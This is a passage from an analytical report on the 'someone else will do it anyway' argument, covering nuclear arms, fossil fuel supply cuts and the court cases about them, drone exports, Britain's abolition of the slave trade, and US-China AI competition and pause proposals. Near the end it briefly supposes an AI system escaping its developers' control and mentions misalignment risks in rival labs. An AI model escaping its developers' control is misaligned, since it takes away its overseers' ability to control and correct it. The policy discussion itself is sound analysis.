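Nobody knows exactly how many warheads the Soviet Union and then Russia destroyed, because the two sides never agreed on inspections or exchanged full lists. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range weapons in 1991 run from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, and recent estimates for Russia are between 1,000 and 2,000, so the reduction was clearly very large. But American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia did not fully keep its promises, particularly on weapons for its ground forces.

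### Comparing the five cases

| Weapon | Was a rival going ahead? | Timing | Effect on the rival | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany was not; the Soviet Union was, slowly | First Soviet test four years after the American one | Hiroshima made the Soviet project urgent | Seemed very high until late 1944 |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Three years after the American one | American decision and tests sped up Soviet work | Low for the country, on York's account; high for Truman |
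| Biological weapons | Yes, it already had them | No lag | Soviet programme grew, for disputed reasons | Low |
| MIRVs | Probably, in time | Four to five years after the American ones | American deployment probably hastened the Soviet one | Uncertain; lower after the 1972 limit on defences |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | It already had them | Matching cuts within eight days | Soviet Union cut too, partly for its own reasons | Low |

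People who said "they will do it anyway" were right about the Soviet Union more often than not. But there is no good evidence in any of these cases that it built a weapon *because* the United States had held back. The biological weapons programme comes closest, but Soviet scientists seem to have thought that the Americans were still working on theirs. With the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and probably MIRVs, the Soviet Union went faster because the United States had gone first. The two countries' efforts were mostly strategic complements, meaning that each had more reason to build when the other did.

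That is weaker evidence for restraint than it may seem. The United States went ahead in those three cases, so nobody saw what would have happened if it had not, and York's dates for a Soviet hydrogen bomb are an expert's guess. In the two cases where the United States held back, it gave up weapons it hardly needed. Governments presumably find it easiest to hold back when K is small, so these cases don't show how a rival would respond if a state gave up something it valued highly.

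Five cases are also very few, and all involve the same two countries. They are famous partly because people later regretted or admired what happened, so they are a poor sample. New records can also change what we conclude about a case. In 1982 Bundy saw no evidence that the Soviet Union had hesitated over the hydrogen bomb. Fourteen years later Goncharov showed that its leaders had waited for Truman. Nobody has found a document showing what they would have done if he had decided against the bomb.

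AI differs from these weapons in ways that affect several terms of the formula. AI companies have millions of paying customers, so K includes lost income as well as lost security. Followers can also copy AI faster. The Soviet Union took three years to match the first American hydrogen bomb, even with its spies, while DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's o1. Fermi and Rabi could rely on a hydrogen bomb test being detectable from another continent, but an AI lab can begin a training run without its competitors noticing.

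## What happens when a country stops selling

A government that stops selling something can often see where its customers go instead, whereas one that stops building a weapon has to guess what its rivals are doing in secret. For goods with a world price, such as oil, economists can also estimate how much of the lost supply other sellers will replace.

### The seller's formula

A country that stops selling withdraws supply, as a worker does by refusing a job, so the formula for jobs applies here too. The price rises slightly, and the remaining sellers fill part of the gap. If E_S is their supply elasticity and E_D the elasticity of demand,

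fall in total sales = E_D / (E_S + E_D)

ρ = E_S / (E_S + E_D)

With E_S = 2 and E_D = 1, other sellers replace two thirds of the unit, and total sales fall by the remaining third. If a buyer in the same market gave up a unit, other buyers would take up one third of it. The seller's and buyer's replacement rates always add up to one, so "someone else will" can't be completely true of both, and refusing to sell achieves a lot in a market where a boycott achieves little.

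If a country cuts its production and its consumption by the same amount, the price stays the same, so others don't produce or use more in response. Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* therefore recommends combining limits on drilling with policies that reduce demand, such as fuel economy standards.

### Oil and coal left in the ground

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) collects 21 estimates of the demand elasticity for crude oil, which average 0.33, and nine of the supply elasticity, which average 0.42. With these averages, the formula gives a ρ of 0.56. When Prest, Fell and colleagues drew pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times, the average ρ was 0.57. Resources for the Future's *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon Emissions?* gives a 95 percent range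 of about 0.36 to 0.79.

ρ could reach 1 only if drivers and factories used the same amount of oil whatever its price, or if other producers could pump any amount at the same cost per barrel. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible.

They also compared emissions from 586 oil and gas fields, which gives us h and h′. Producing and burning an average barrel releases the equivalent of about 520 kg of carbon dioxide, while a barrel from Canada's oil sands releases about 650 kg. If Canada leaves a barrel of the latter in the ground and average oil replaces 57 percent of it, emissions fall by

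650 − 0.57 × 520 ≈ 350 kg

If other oil sands fields supply the replacement, emissions fall by only 280 kg. Across 1.53 million simulations with different fields and elasticities, withdrawing a barrel reduced emissions 98.7 percent of the time. Withdrawal could increase emissions if a country withdrew fairly clean oil and much dirtier oil replaced most of it.

Nobody can observe the replacement barrel, so these estimates depend on the elasticities. They also depend on other producers eventually leaving some oil unused. In a classic model of mining by the economist Harold Hotelling, producers eventually extract everything, and a higher price only makes them do it sooner. The long-run replacement rate would then be zero, because they would extract no extra oil in total. Prest and colleagues think there is little evidence for this model.

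*Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands* (Prest 2022), by the same lead researcher, examines a ban on new oil and gas leases on American federal land. According to an earlier summary of the work by Resources for the Future, the ban would cut emissions from federal production by an average of more than 300 million tonnes a year. Emissions from other producers would offset about two thirds of that, leaving a global cut of around 100 million tonnes a year. The government would also lose more than $5 billion a year in royalties. That loss is part of K and comes to about $50 for each tonne avoided.

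The replacement can also be a different fuel. The Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2016 that ending federal coal leases would cut emissions by 107 million tons a year, but power stations burning more gas would add back 36 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuels on Federal Lands*.

*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) models what would happen if Norway pumped less oil. It treats OPEC, the group of large oil exporters, as one seller that adjusts its output to earn as much as it can. When Norway leaves oil containing one tonne of carbon dioxide in the ground, other oil producers replace 0.55 tonnes. Some customers switch to coal and gas, which adds 0.09 tonnes. Norwegian oil also takes less energy to extract than most of its replacements. The net saving is 0.35 tonnes, but this estimate changes a good deal with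 the assumptions.

| Assumption about the oil market | Net saving per tonne |
|---|---|
| OPEC keeps the price fixed | 0.005 |
| Supply twice as elastic as demand | 0.20 |
| OPEC maximises its income | 0.35 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 |
| Demand twice as elastic as supply | 0.53 |

"Someone else will sell it" is almost exactly right only in the top row, which requires another seller to have a policy of filling any gap in supply. If Norway's government believes OPEC behaves that way, it has no climate reason to cut production.

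In the main case, though, Fæhn and colleagues conclude that Norway should make about two thirds of its contribution to cutting global emissions by producing less oil. Reducing consumption by a tonne saves more than reducing production by a tonne, 0.68 tonnes net, but it costs Norway much more. Norway's least profitable oil fields earn so little that K is small. Cutting consumption alone would more than double the total cost. Abstention can therefore be the cheaper policy even when the replacement rate is high.

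### What judges have made of the argument

The US Bureau of Land Management used the argument in 2010 to justify approving four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases extended the life of two mines that together produced about a fifth of American coal. The Bureau accepted that burning the coal would release 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about 6 percent of the national total, but said other mines would supply the same amount of coal if it refused.

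In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, a federal appeals court called this "perfect substitution" assumption irrational and found no evidence for it in the Bureau's files (Briscoe, 2017). The Bureau had predicted that the replacement coal would cost more, but denied that a higher price would reduce demand. But in a government forecast that the Bureau relied on elsewhere, coal prices 52 percent higher led to 16 percent less coal use by 2030.

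The environmental groups won the argument about ρ, but the ruling didn't stop any coal mining. The court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining under three of them.

In 2020 another federal appeals court considered a stronger version of the claim. Officials had calculated that an offshore oil project in Alaska would lower emissions, because dirtier foreign oil would otherwise take its place. The court rejected the calculation because officials had left out how much less oil people abroad would use if the project didn't go ahead and the price rose.

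Gloucester Resources wanted to mine coking coal, which steelmakers use, at Rocky Hill in New South Wales, Australia. The company's experts told the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) that steelmakers had few alternatives to it. If so, demand responds weakly to price and ρ is high. An expert for the mine's opponents replied that demand for coking coal would fall by 39 percent by 2040 if governments acted to limit warming to two degrees, and that new technology might replace it altogether.

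Chief Judge Brian Preston refused permission for the mine. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), his review of the expert evidence allowed him to dismiss the substitution defence. He also objected to it in principle, reasoning that a hypothetical mine elsewhere does not justify approving a real one that will certainly do harm. Later that year a state commission rejected another large coal mine, Bylong, on similar climate grounds, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*.

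Preston's point about certainty is weaker than it looks, because a replacement that is only likely still counts in proportion to its likelihood. The coal market is so large that we can be confident other mines will supply some of the missing coal, even if we can't name them. We can be almost as confident that they won't supply all of it, which is enough to refute the company's claim.

In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that the council had acted unlawfully by approving an oil well without assessing the emissions from burning its oil. The only issue was whether those emissions were effects of the project, and Estates Gazette quotes the judgment's answer: "It seems to me plain that they are." The judgment also cited a United Nations report estimating that each barrel left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, which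 implies a ρ between 0.4 and 0.8.

The ruling requires councils to count h, the full amount that the well's oil will emit, but they may still approve the well. That figure is reasonable for telling the public what a project does. A council that wants to know what refusing would achieve still has to estimate how much other oil would replace the well's.

Three months later the High Court in London cancelled the planning permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, in north-west England. The developer had argued that its coal would displace American coal instead of adding to it, and the judge found that the government had not dealt with the point properly. In May 2025, by contrast, the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews. It ruled that officials assessing a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling the railway would encourage. The Wyoming case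 differs because the Bureau was approving the mining itself, but similar challenges have probably become harder to win.

### Arms sales and armed drones

In July 2002 Tony Blair said that Britain could close its defence industry, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", as Butterflies and Wheels quotes him. People usually ask their government to refuse a particular sale, which costs far less than closing the whole industry, so Blair's remark combined a plausible claim about ρ with an unusually large K.

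The seller's formula doesn't fit arms sales well, because a few governments control the supply and choose their customers for political reasons, and a fighter jet comes with years of training and spare parts. It makes more sense to look at what particular customers did after a country refused to sell to them.

The United States restricted exports of armed drones for years. Members of the 1987 Missile Technology Control Regime agree to normally refuse to export unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, which includes the American Reaper. The United States sold armed Reapers to Britain but turned down requests for armed drones from Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

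China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to all three. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 280 Chinese deliveries to 17 countries over roughly a decade to 2022, and 12 American deliveries, all to Britain and France.

Those totals overstate the replacement, because China built its export drones to make money and would have sold many of them anyway, some to countries the United States would never have supplied. But for the Gulf states and Jordan, which had asked Washington first, ρ was close to 1 and the lag was a few years at most.

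The replacement was often a worse weapon. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's ten or more Chinese CH-4 drones fit to fly. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year. Poor support lowers h′ because grounded drones can't kill anyone. But Chinese drones cost a fraction as much as a Reaper, so a customer could buy more of them.

The political effects are harder to judge. American sales come with limits on use, and a buyer that breaks them risks losing spare parts. Chinese sales have carried fewer conditions. In January 2020 a drone strike killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, and a BBC investigation concluded that the drone was a Chinese-made Wing Loong II operated by the United Arab Emirates, which denied responsibility. An American supplier might have been able to prevent such a strike. But the Saudi-led coalition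 killed many civilians in Yemen with American and British aircraft, so American supply did little to protect civilians there.

Refusing one customer may also have created a new competitor. The United States refused to sell armed drones to Turkey, which developed its own, including the Bayraktar TB2, and has since sold that model to more than 30 countries. Turkey already wanted its own arms industry, but the refusal gave it another reason to hurry. The loss from this new competition belongs in R because it goes well beyond the drones Turkey would have bought.

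American officials began loosening the rules in 2015, when they agreed to consider exports of armed drones case by case. They loosened them further in 2018, citing Chinese competition as a reason. In 2020 they stopped applying the presumption against exports to drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour, which includes the Reaper. In 2025 they decided to review exports of large drones much as they review those of crewed aircraft.

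After the change, Washington approved a sale of 18 drones to the Emirates in November 2020, but the Emirates suspended talks a year later, partly over limits on how they could use American equipment. A country that already owns Chinese drones can more easily reject such terms. American restraint had therefore reduced Washington's influence as well as its sales, though the loss of influence was smaller than officials implied if the conditions would have done little good.

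### Britain gives up the slave trade

In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country's. Opponents of abolition told Parliament that if Britain stopped, its rivals would take over the trade and just as many people would suffer.

The prime minister, William Pitt, answered them in the House of Commons in April 1792. He asked how the trade could ever end if every country waited for all the others to agree. He said that no country was more deeply involved than Britain or more likely to serve as an example. Other countries, he argued, could more fairly say that *they* had no reason to stop while Britain carried on. By giving them this excuse, he said, Britain would "have to answer for their crimes, as well as our own".

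In this report's terms, Pitt thought the reaction slope was positive, and that using the replacement excuse helped make that excuse true. The Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the Lords held it up, and Parliament did not ban the slave trade until 1807.

We can check both sides' predictions against the SlaveVoyages database, which historians compiled from shipping records. It gives estimates of how many enslaved people each country's ships took on board in Africa.

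| Period | British ships | Other ships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 749,000 | 1,260,000 | 2,009,000 |
| 1801–1825 | 284,000 | 1,593,000 | 1,877,000 |
| 1826–1850 | 0 | 1,771,000 | 1,771,000 |
| 1851–1866 | 0 | 226,000 | 226,000 |

For decades, Pitt's opponents seemed to be largely right. Between the first period and the third, the British total fell by 749,000, while the total for other countries rose by 511,000, mostly on Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships. If we attribute the whole rise to British abolition, ρ was about 0.68.

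This is probably too high. Planters in Cuba and Brazil were growing much more sugar and coffee, partly because the revolution in Haiti had destroyed the largest sugar producer. They would have bought more captives whatever Britain did. Britain had also closed its own colonies to new captives, so it withdrew as a buyer as well as a carrier. Other carriers replaced British ones where other governments still allowed the trade, but hardly anyone replaced the voyages to Jamaica or Barbados, because the market there had gone.

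Pitt had been too hopeful that Britain's example alone would persuade other countries to stop. Britain spent the next sixty years trying to lower the replacement rate by other means. In 1815, when Portugal banned the slave trade north of the equator, Britain agreed to pay it £300,000 to settle claims over captured ships. In 1817, Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 in return for a wider ban. Treaties with both countries allowed the Royal Navy to search their ships. An 1835 agreement with Spain let the navy seize vessels that carried shackles or far more water casks than their crews needed, even if they had no captives on board.

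When one country allowed searches, traders switched to the flag of another that did not, so each treaty mainly moved the business until few such flags were left. The navy freed about 150,000 of the roughly three million people whom traders shipped after 1807. It also made voyages riskier and more expensive, which would have prevented some of them.

The largest fall came when Britain forced Brazil, a big buyer, to close its market. Brazil had promised to end its imports of enslaved people by 1830 and banned them in 1831, but barely enforced the ban. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil then passed a law it did enforce, and arrivals fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to under 1,000 in 1852.

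The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, including the damage to its sugar trade. Britain could hardly have demanded those treaties while its own ships were carrying slaves, so Pitt was right that it had to stop first. But Cuba kept buying captives until the 1860s, and the trade there collapsed only after the United States agreed in 1862 to let the British navy search American-flagged ships.

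## National AI policy: whether China would build it anyway

Pitt's opponents said that Britain's rivals would continue the slave trade if Britain stopped. American officials now say much the same about China and AI. In May 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated AI". According to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China, "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way". He added that "whoever wins AI, wins".

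Dario Amodei wants AI development to slow down but also fears what China would do. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his prediction that Chinese projects would run the same misalignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Amodei wrote that even if those projects avoided a disaster, China could "militarily dominate democracies".

These remarks combine four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

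- China could soon build AI as powerful as America's.
- It would want to, even if the United States stopped.
- It would advance just as fast without American chips and models.
- A Chinese lead would be so harmful that avoiding it justifies the risks of carrying on.

If the first three are true, the reaction slope is zero, as in Bessent's version of the argument, and the argument depends only on the fourth. If the third is false, China would slow down when the United States did, whether or not it wanted to.

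### The gap in models and in chips

In early 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. Nine months is at the high end of the evidence.

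The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In the Epoch AI study *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the centre's capacity from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on four buildings to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips it had installed. Three of the buildings were already running.

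Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

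But Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. That is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. It is also more than Huawei's total sales by March of the 910C, then its main AI processor, which were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s based on Cottier and Bye's estimate. Counting only the data centres inside China therefore badly underestimates what Chinese companies can train.

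China also has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it close the gap. Cheap power lets Huawei make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, but only if Huawei can make enough.

### What China's government and companies want

China's government said in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices among people and businesses by 2027. These plans focus much more on factories, hospitals and public services than on superintelligence.

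Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said the company was working towards superintelligence, and that year it promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together were spending that much on buildings and equipment in less than two months.

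In public, Xi Jinping has been more cautious about AI than Trump. At their September summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The AI researcher David Krueger, who campaigns for a pause, says he concentrates on America because China "has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating".

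Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy with an American licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own industry. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably buy every chip it could. China's leaders seem to care more about not depending on the United States, even if that slows their companies down for a few years.

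China would very likely keep developing powerful AI if the United States stopped. The evidence that it would race to superintelligence regardless is much weaker. But its intentions could change quickly, as Stalin's did after Hiroshima, and the most obvious trigger would be an American breakthrough.

### Chips, copied models and published research

Parekh writes that Chinese labs have relied on the United States for three things: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which they use to train their own. In November 2026 the American government and AI labs moved to block all three. The Commerce Department's new restrictions cover chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

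Published research is harder to withhold. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. American labs now keep more of their methods secret. Chinese labs have published a good deal, and American developers learn from them too, so sharing less American research would slow China less than it once might have.

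Export controls are meant to lower the replacement rate, ρ, which most people who say "China will build it anyway" treat as fixed. If China can't get enough chips to replace the work that American labs give up, an American pause achieves more.

But refusing to sell chips is also abstaining, and somebody else may supply them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese competitors. He was probably right that they gave Huawei more customers and a stronger reason to improve. But Huawei can now replace only a small part of what Nvidia would have sold. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because the controls also limit its access to manufacturing equipment.

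Renting chips abroad has been the bigger loophole. When Washington stopped companies from shipping the best US chips to China, Chinese companies rented the same chips in other countries, much as slave traders switched to the flags of countries that did not allow searches. ServerNews reported in October that rented capacity would reach 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the new restrictions, which will work best if they apply everywhere at once.

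Controls have another drawback, which belongs in R: a very large American lead could provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI before the advantage became permanent.

### Spending a nine-month lead

A country, like a lab, can use its lead to pause. If the United States is L months ahead and stops for P months while China continues at its usual speed, the US lead shrinks to L − P months. The United States therefore stays ahead if the pause is shorter than L months.

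If the United States pauses on its own, it delays the first dangerous system by the length of the pause, but by no more than its lead over China, because after that China would build one first. If the lead is nine months, the delay is at most nine months, however long the pause.

A pause shortens the American lead by less if China depends on American work. For example, if China's progress slows by a third during the pause because it has less to copy, each month of pause shortens the lead by two thirds of a month.

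| Length of pause | Lead left if China keeps its speed | Lead left if China slows by a third |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 9 months | none | 3 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 3 months | 1 month |

The one third is only an illustration, since nobody has a good estimate of how much China would slow down.

The example assumes that everyone knows L. If the true lead is equally likely to be anything from four to nine months, and China keeps its speed, a six-month pause has a 40 percent chance of losing first place. The example also treats a three-month lead as almost as good as a nine-month one, although a shorter lead leaves less time for caution later. If AI systems take over AI research, three months could become an enormous difference in ability.

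Other omissions make a pause look more damaging than it is. American companies could keep building data centres while their training runs were on hold, then use the extra capacity to catch up. The country with the best model also may not be the most powerful. Bauschard points out that the other country might use AI in more factories, vehicles and weapons. He argues that a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack. A three-month lead on a general test may not do that.

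The example is also only about which country comes first. If the United States used its six months well, its system would be safer. The Chinese system would still arrive on its original date, and would be no safer unless Chinese developers could use what the Americans had learned.

### How much time each plan needs

Amodei accepts the arithmetic. According to Bauschard, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

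1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every leading company admits outside evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked. Some of this is legally difficult without government help.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

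Throughout, he wants the United States to keep its export controls. In September he asked it not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but the highest estimate of the lead is nine months. By his own rule, the plan's first two steps can't safely provide a year unless export controls lengthen the lead or China slows down too. The third step is therefore more important than its place at the end of the list suggests.

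Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, makes a similar criticism. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead, so an international agreement is probably essential. He would therefore pause first and negotiate during the pause. If the talks failed, he would look for ways to slow China down while American development resumed. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that become more capable without becoming safer.

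The risk in Lifland's order is that the talks could take six months and fail, using up most of the United States' lead. The country would have gained six months of safety research and learned what China would do, but it would have much less time left for a pause when AI became more dangerous.

One of the agreements he would like to see comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Their draft, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts work towards superintelligence. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed in 2022. Countries would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into sites that inspectors could monitor, and would ban some research. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers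 admitted that governments lacked the political will for this, and that better training methods could make the limits too loose.

The Horinger study gives some idea of how hard monitoring would be. Outsiders could find the site, count its cooling units and see that fans were turning. But their estimate of its computing power could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and a photograph can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agreement would need inspectors or monitoring devices at the sites.

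### "A gift to China" and a "Cold War" tactic

Some American and British commentators think that even Amodei's plan concedes too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and he thinks the plan threatens both. Requiring an owner to stay in control of a model would rule out open-weight models. Leavy says China already leads in these, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months.

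That is a reasonable point about K, because a country gains influence when others rely on its models. But a model's popularity is weak evidence of danger. People may use a model because it is free and easy to adapt, even if it is well behind the best closed ones.

Most campaigners for an AI pause do not want the United States to stop alone, although people who call a pause a gift to China often assume that it would. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* argues that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not want any country to stop alone and fall behind. Lifland is an exception. He would have the United States start before China agreed, so his critics can fairly ask what the country would lose in the meantime.

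In China, people accused Amodei of wanting to hold their country back. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing compared the calls for a slowdown to a Cold War playbook. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that China's cooperation is needed while asking for restrictions to slow China down.

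Xiang has found a real difficulty. Export controls make an American slowdown safer for the United States, but they also give China a reason to think the slowdown is a trick to keep it behind. Amodei may be right to want both the controls and a slowdown, but he is asking China to help preserve a lead that he says the United States should use to protect itself from China.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. Controls would then be something to trade away instead of a permanent policy. The threat would work only if China believed the United States would lift the controls in return.

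### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments put the agreements in writing, the US in a White House fact sheet that calls AI "super intelligence" and China in *Urgent* (2026), from its state news agency, Xinhua. *Urgent* also said the next round of talks would be in November.

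The published terms don't explain which incidents are serious enough to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

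Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

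The White House accord of 29 September is written but voluntary, and China is not part of it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six American companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) says the White House is considering whether to make the terms binding.

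The American and Chinese governments have not committed in writing to limit how fast either country develops AI, but the incident channel could affect what they do later. If an American or Chinese system escaped its developers' control, a prompt warning through the channel would give both governments the same evidence of danger, and each would know that the other had seen it.

### When a smaller country holds back

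Britain can't affect the race much by declining to train large models. Its most powerful supercomputer, Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 chips, roughly half a percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Britain banned frontier training, London-based Google DeepMind could move the work to California. That would put ρ close to 1, and Britain would lose the jobs and much of its influence over the company.

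A country with many customers can have more effect, because companies can't serve them from elsewhere without following its rules. Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The regulator changed how a company treated its users, though it didn't reduce the amount of AI in the world. The European Union can ask for more, since a developer would lose a far larger market by staying away.

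Countries that host data centres can help to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. If Malaysia alone refused to rent to them, its neighbours would probably take most of the business, but if every host refused, Chinese companies would have to rely on the chips they could get at home.

The Netherlands can change the outcome almost by itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced processors. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML export them to China, and no other country has been able to supply one. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype but had not yet made working chips with it, and that the Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028. Even if China meets that target, the Dutch refusal will have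 delayed China by up to nine years.
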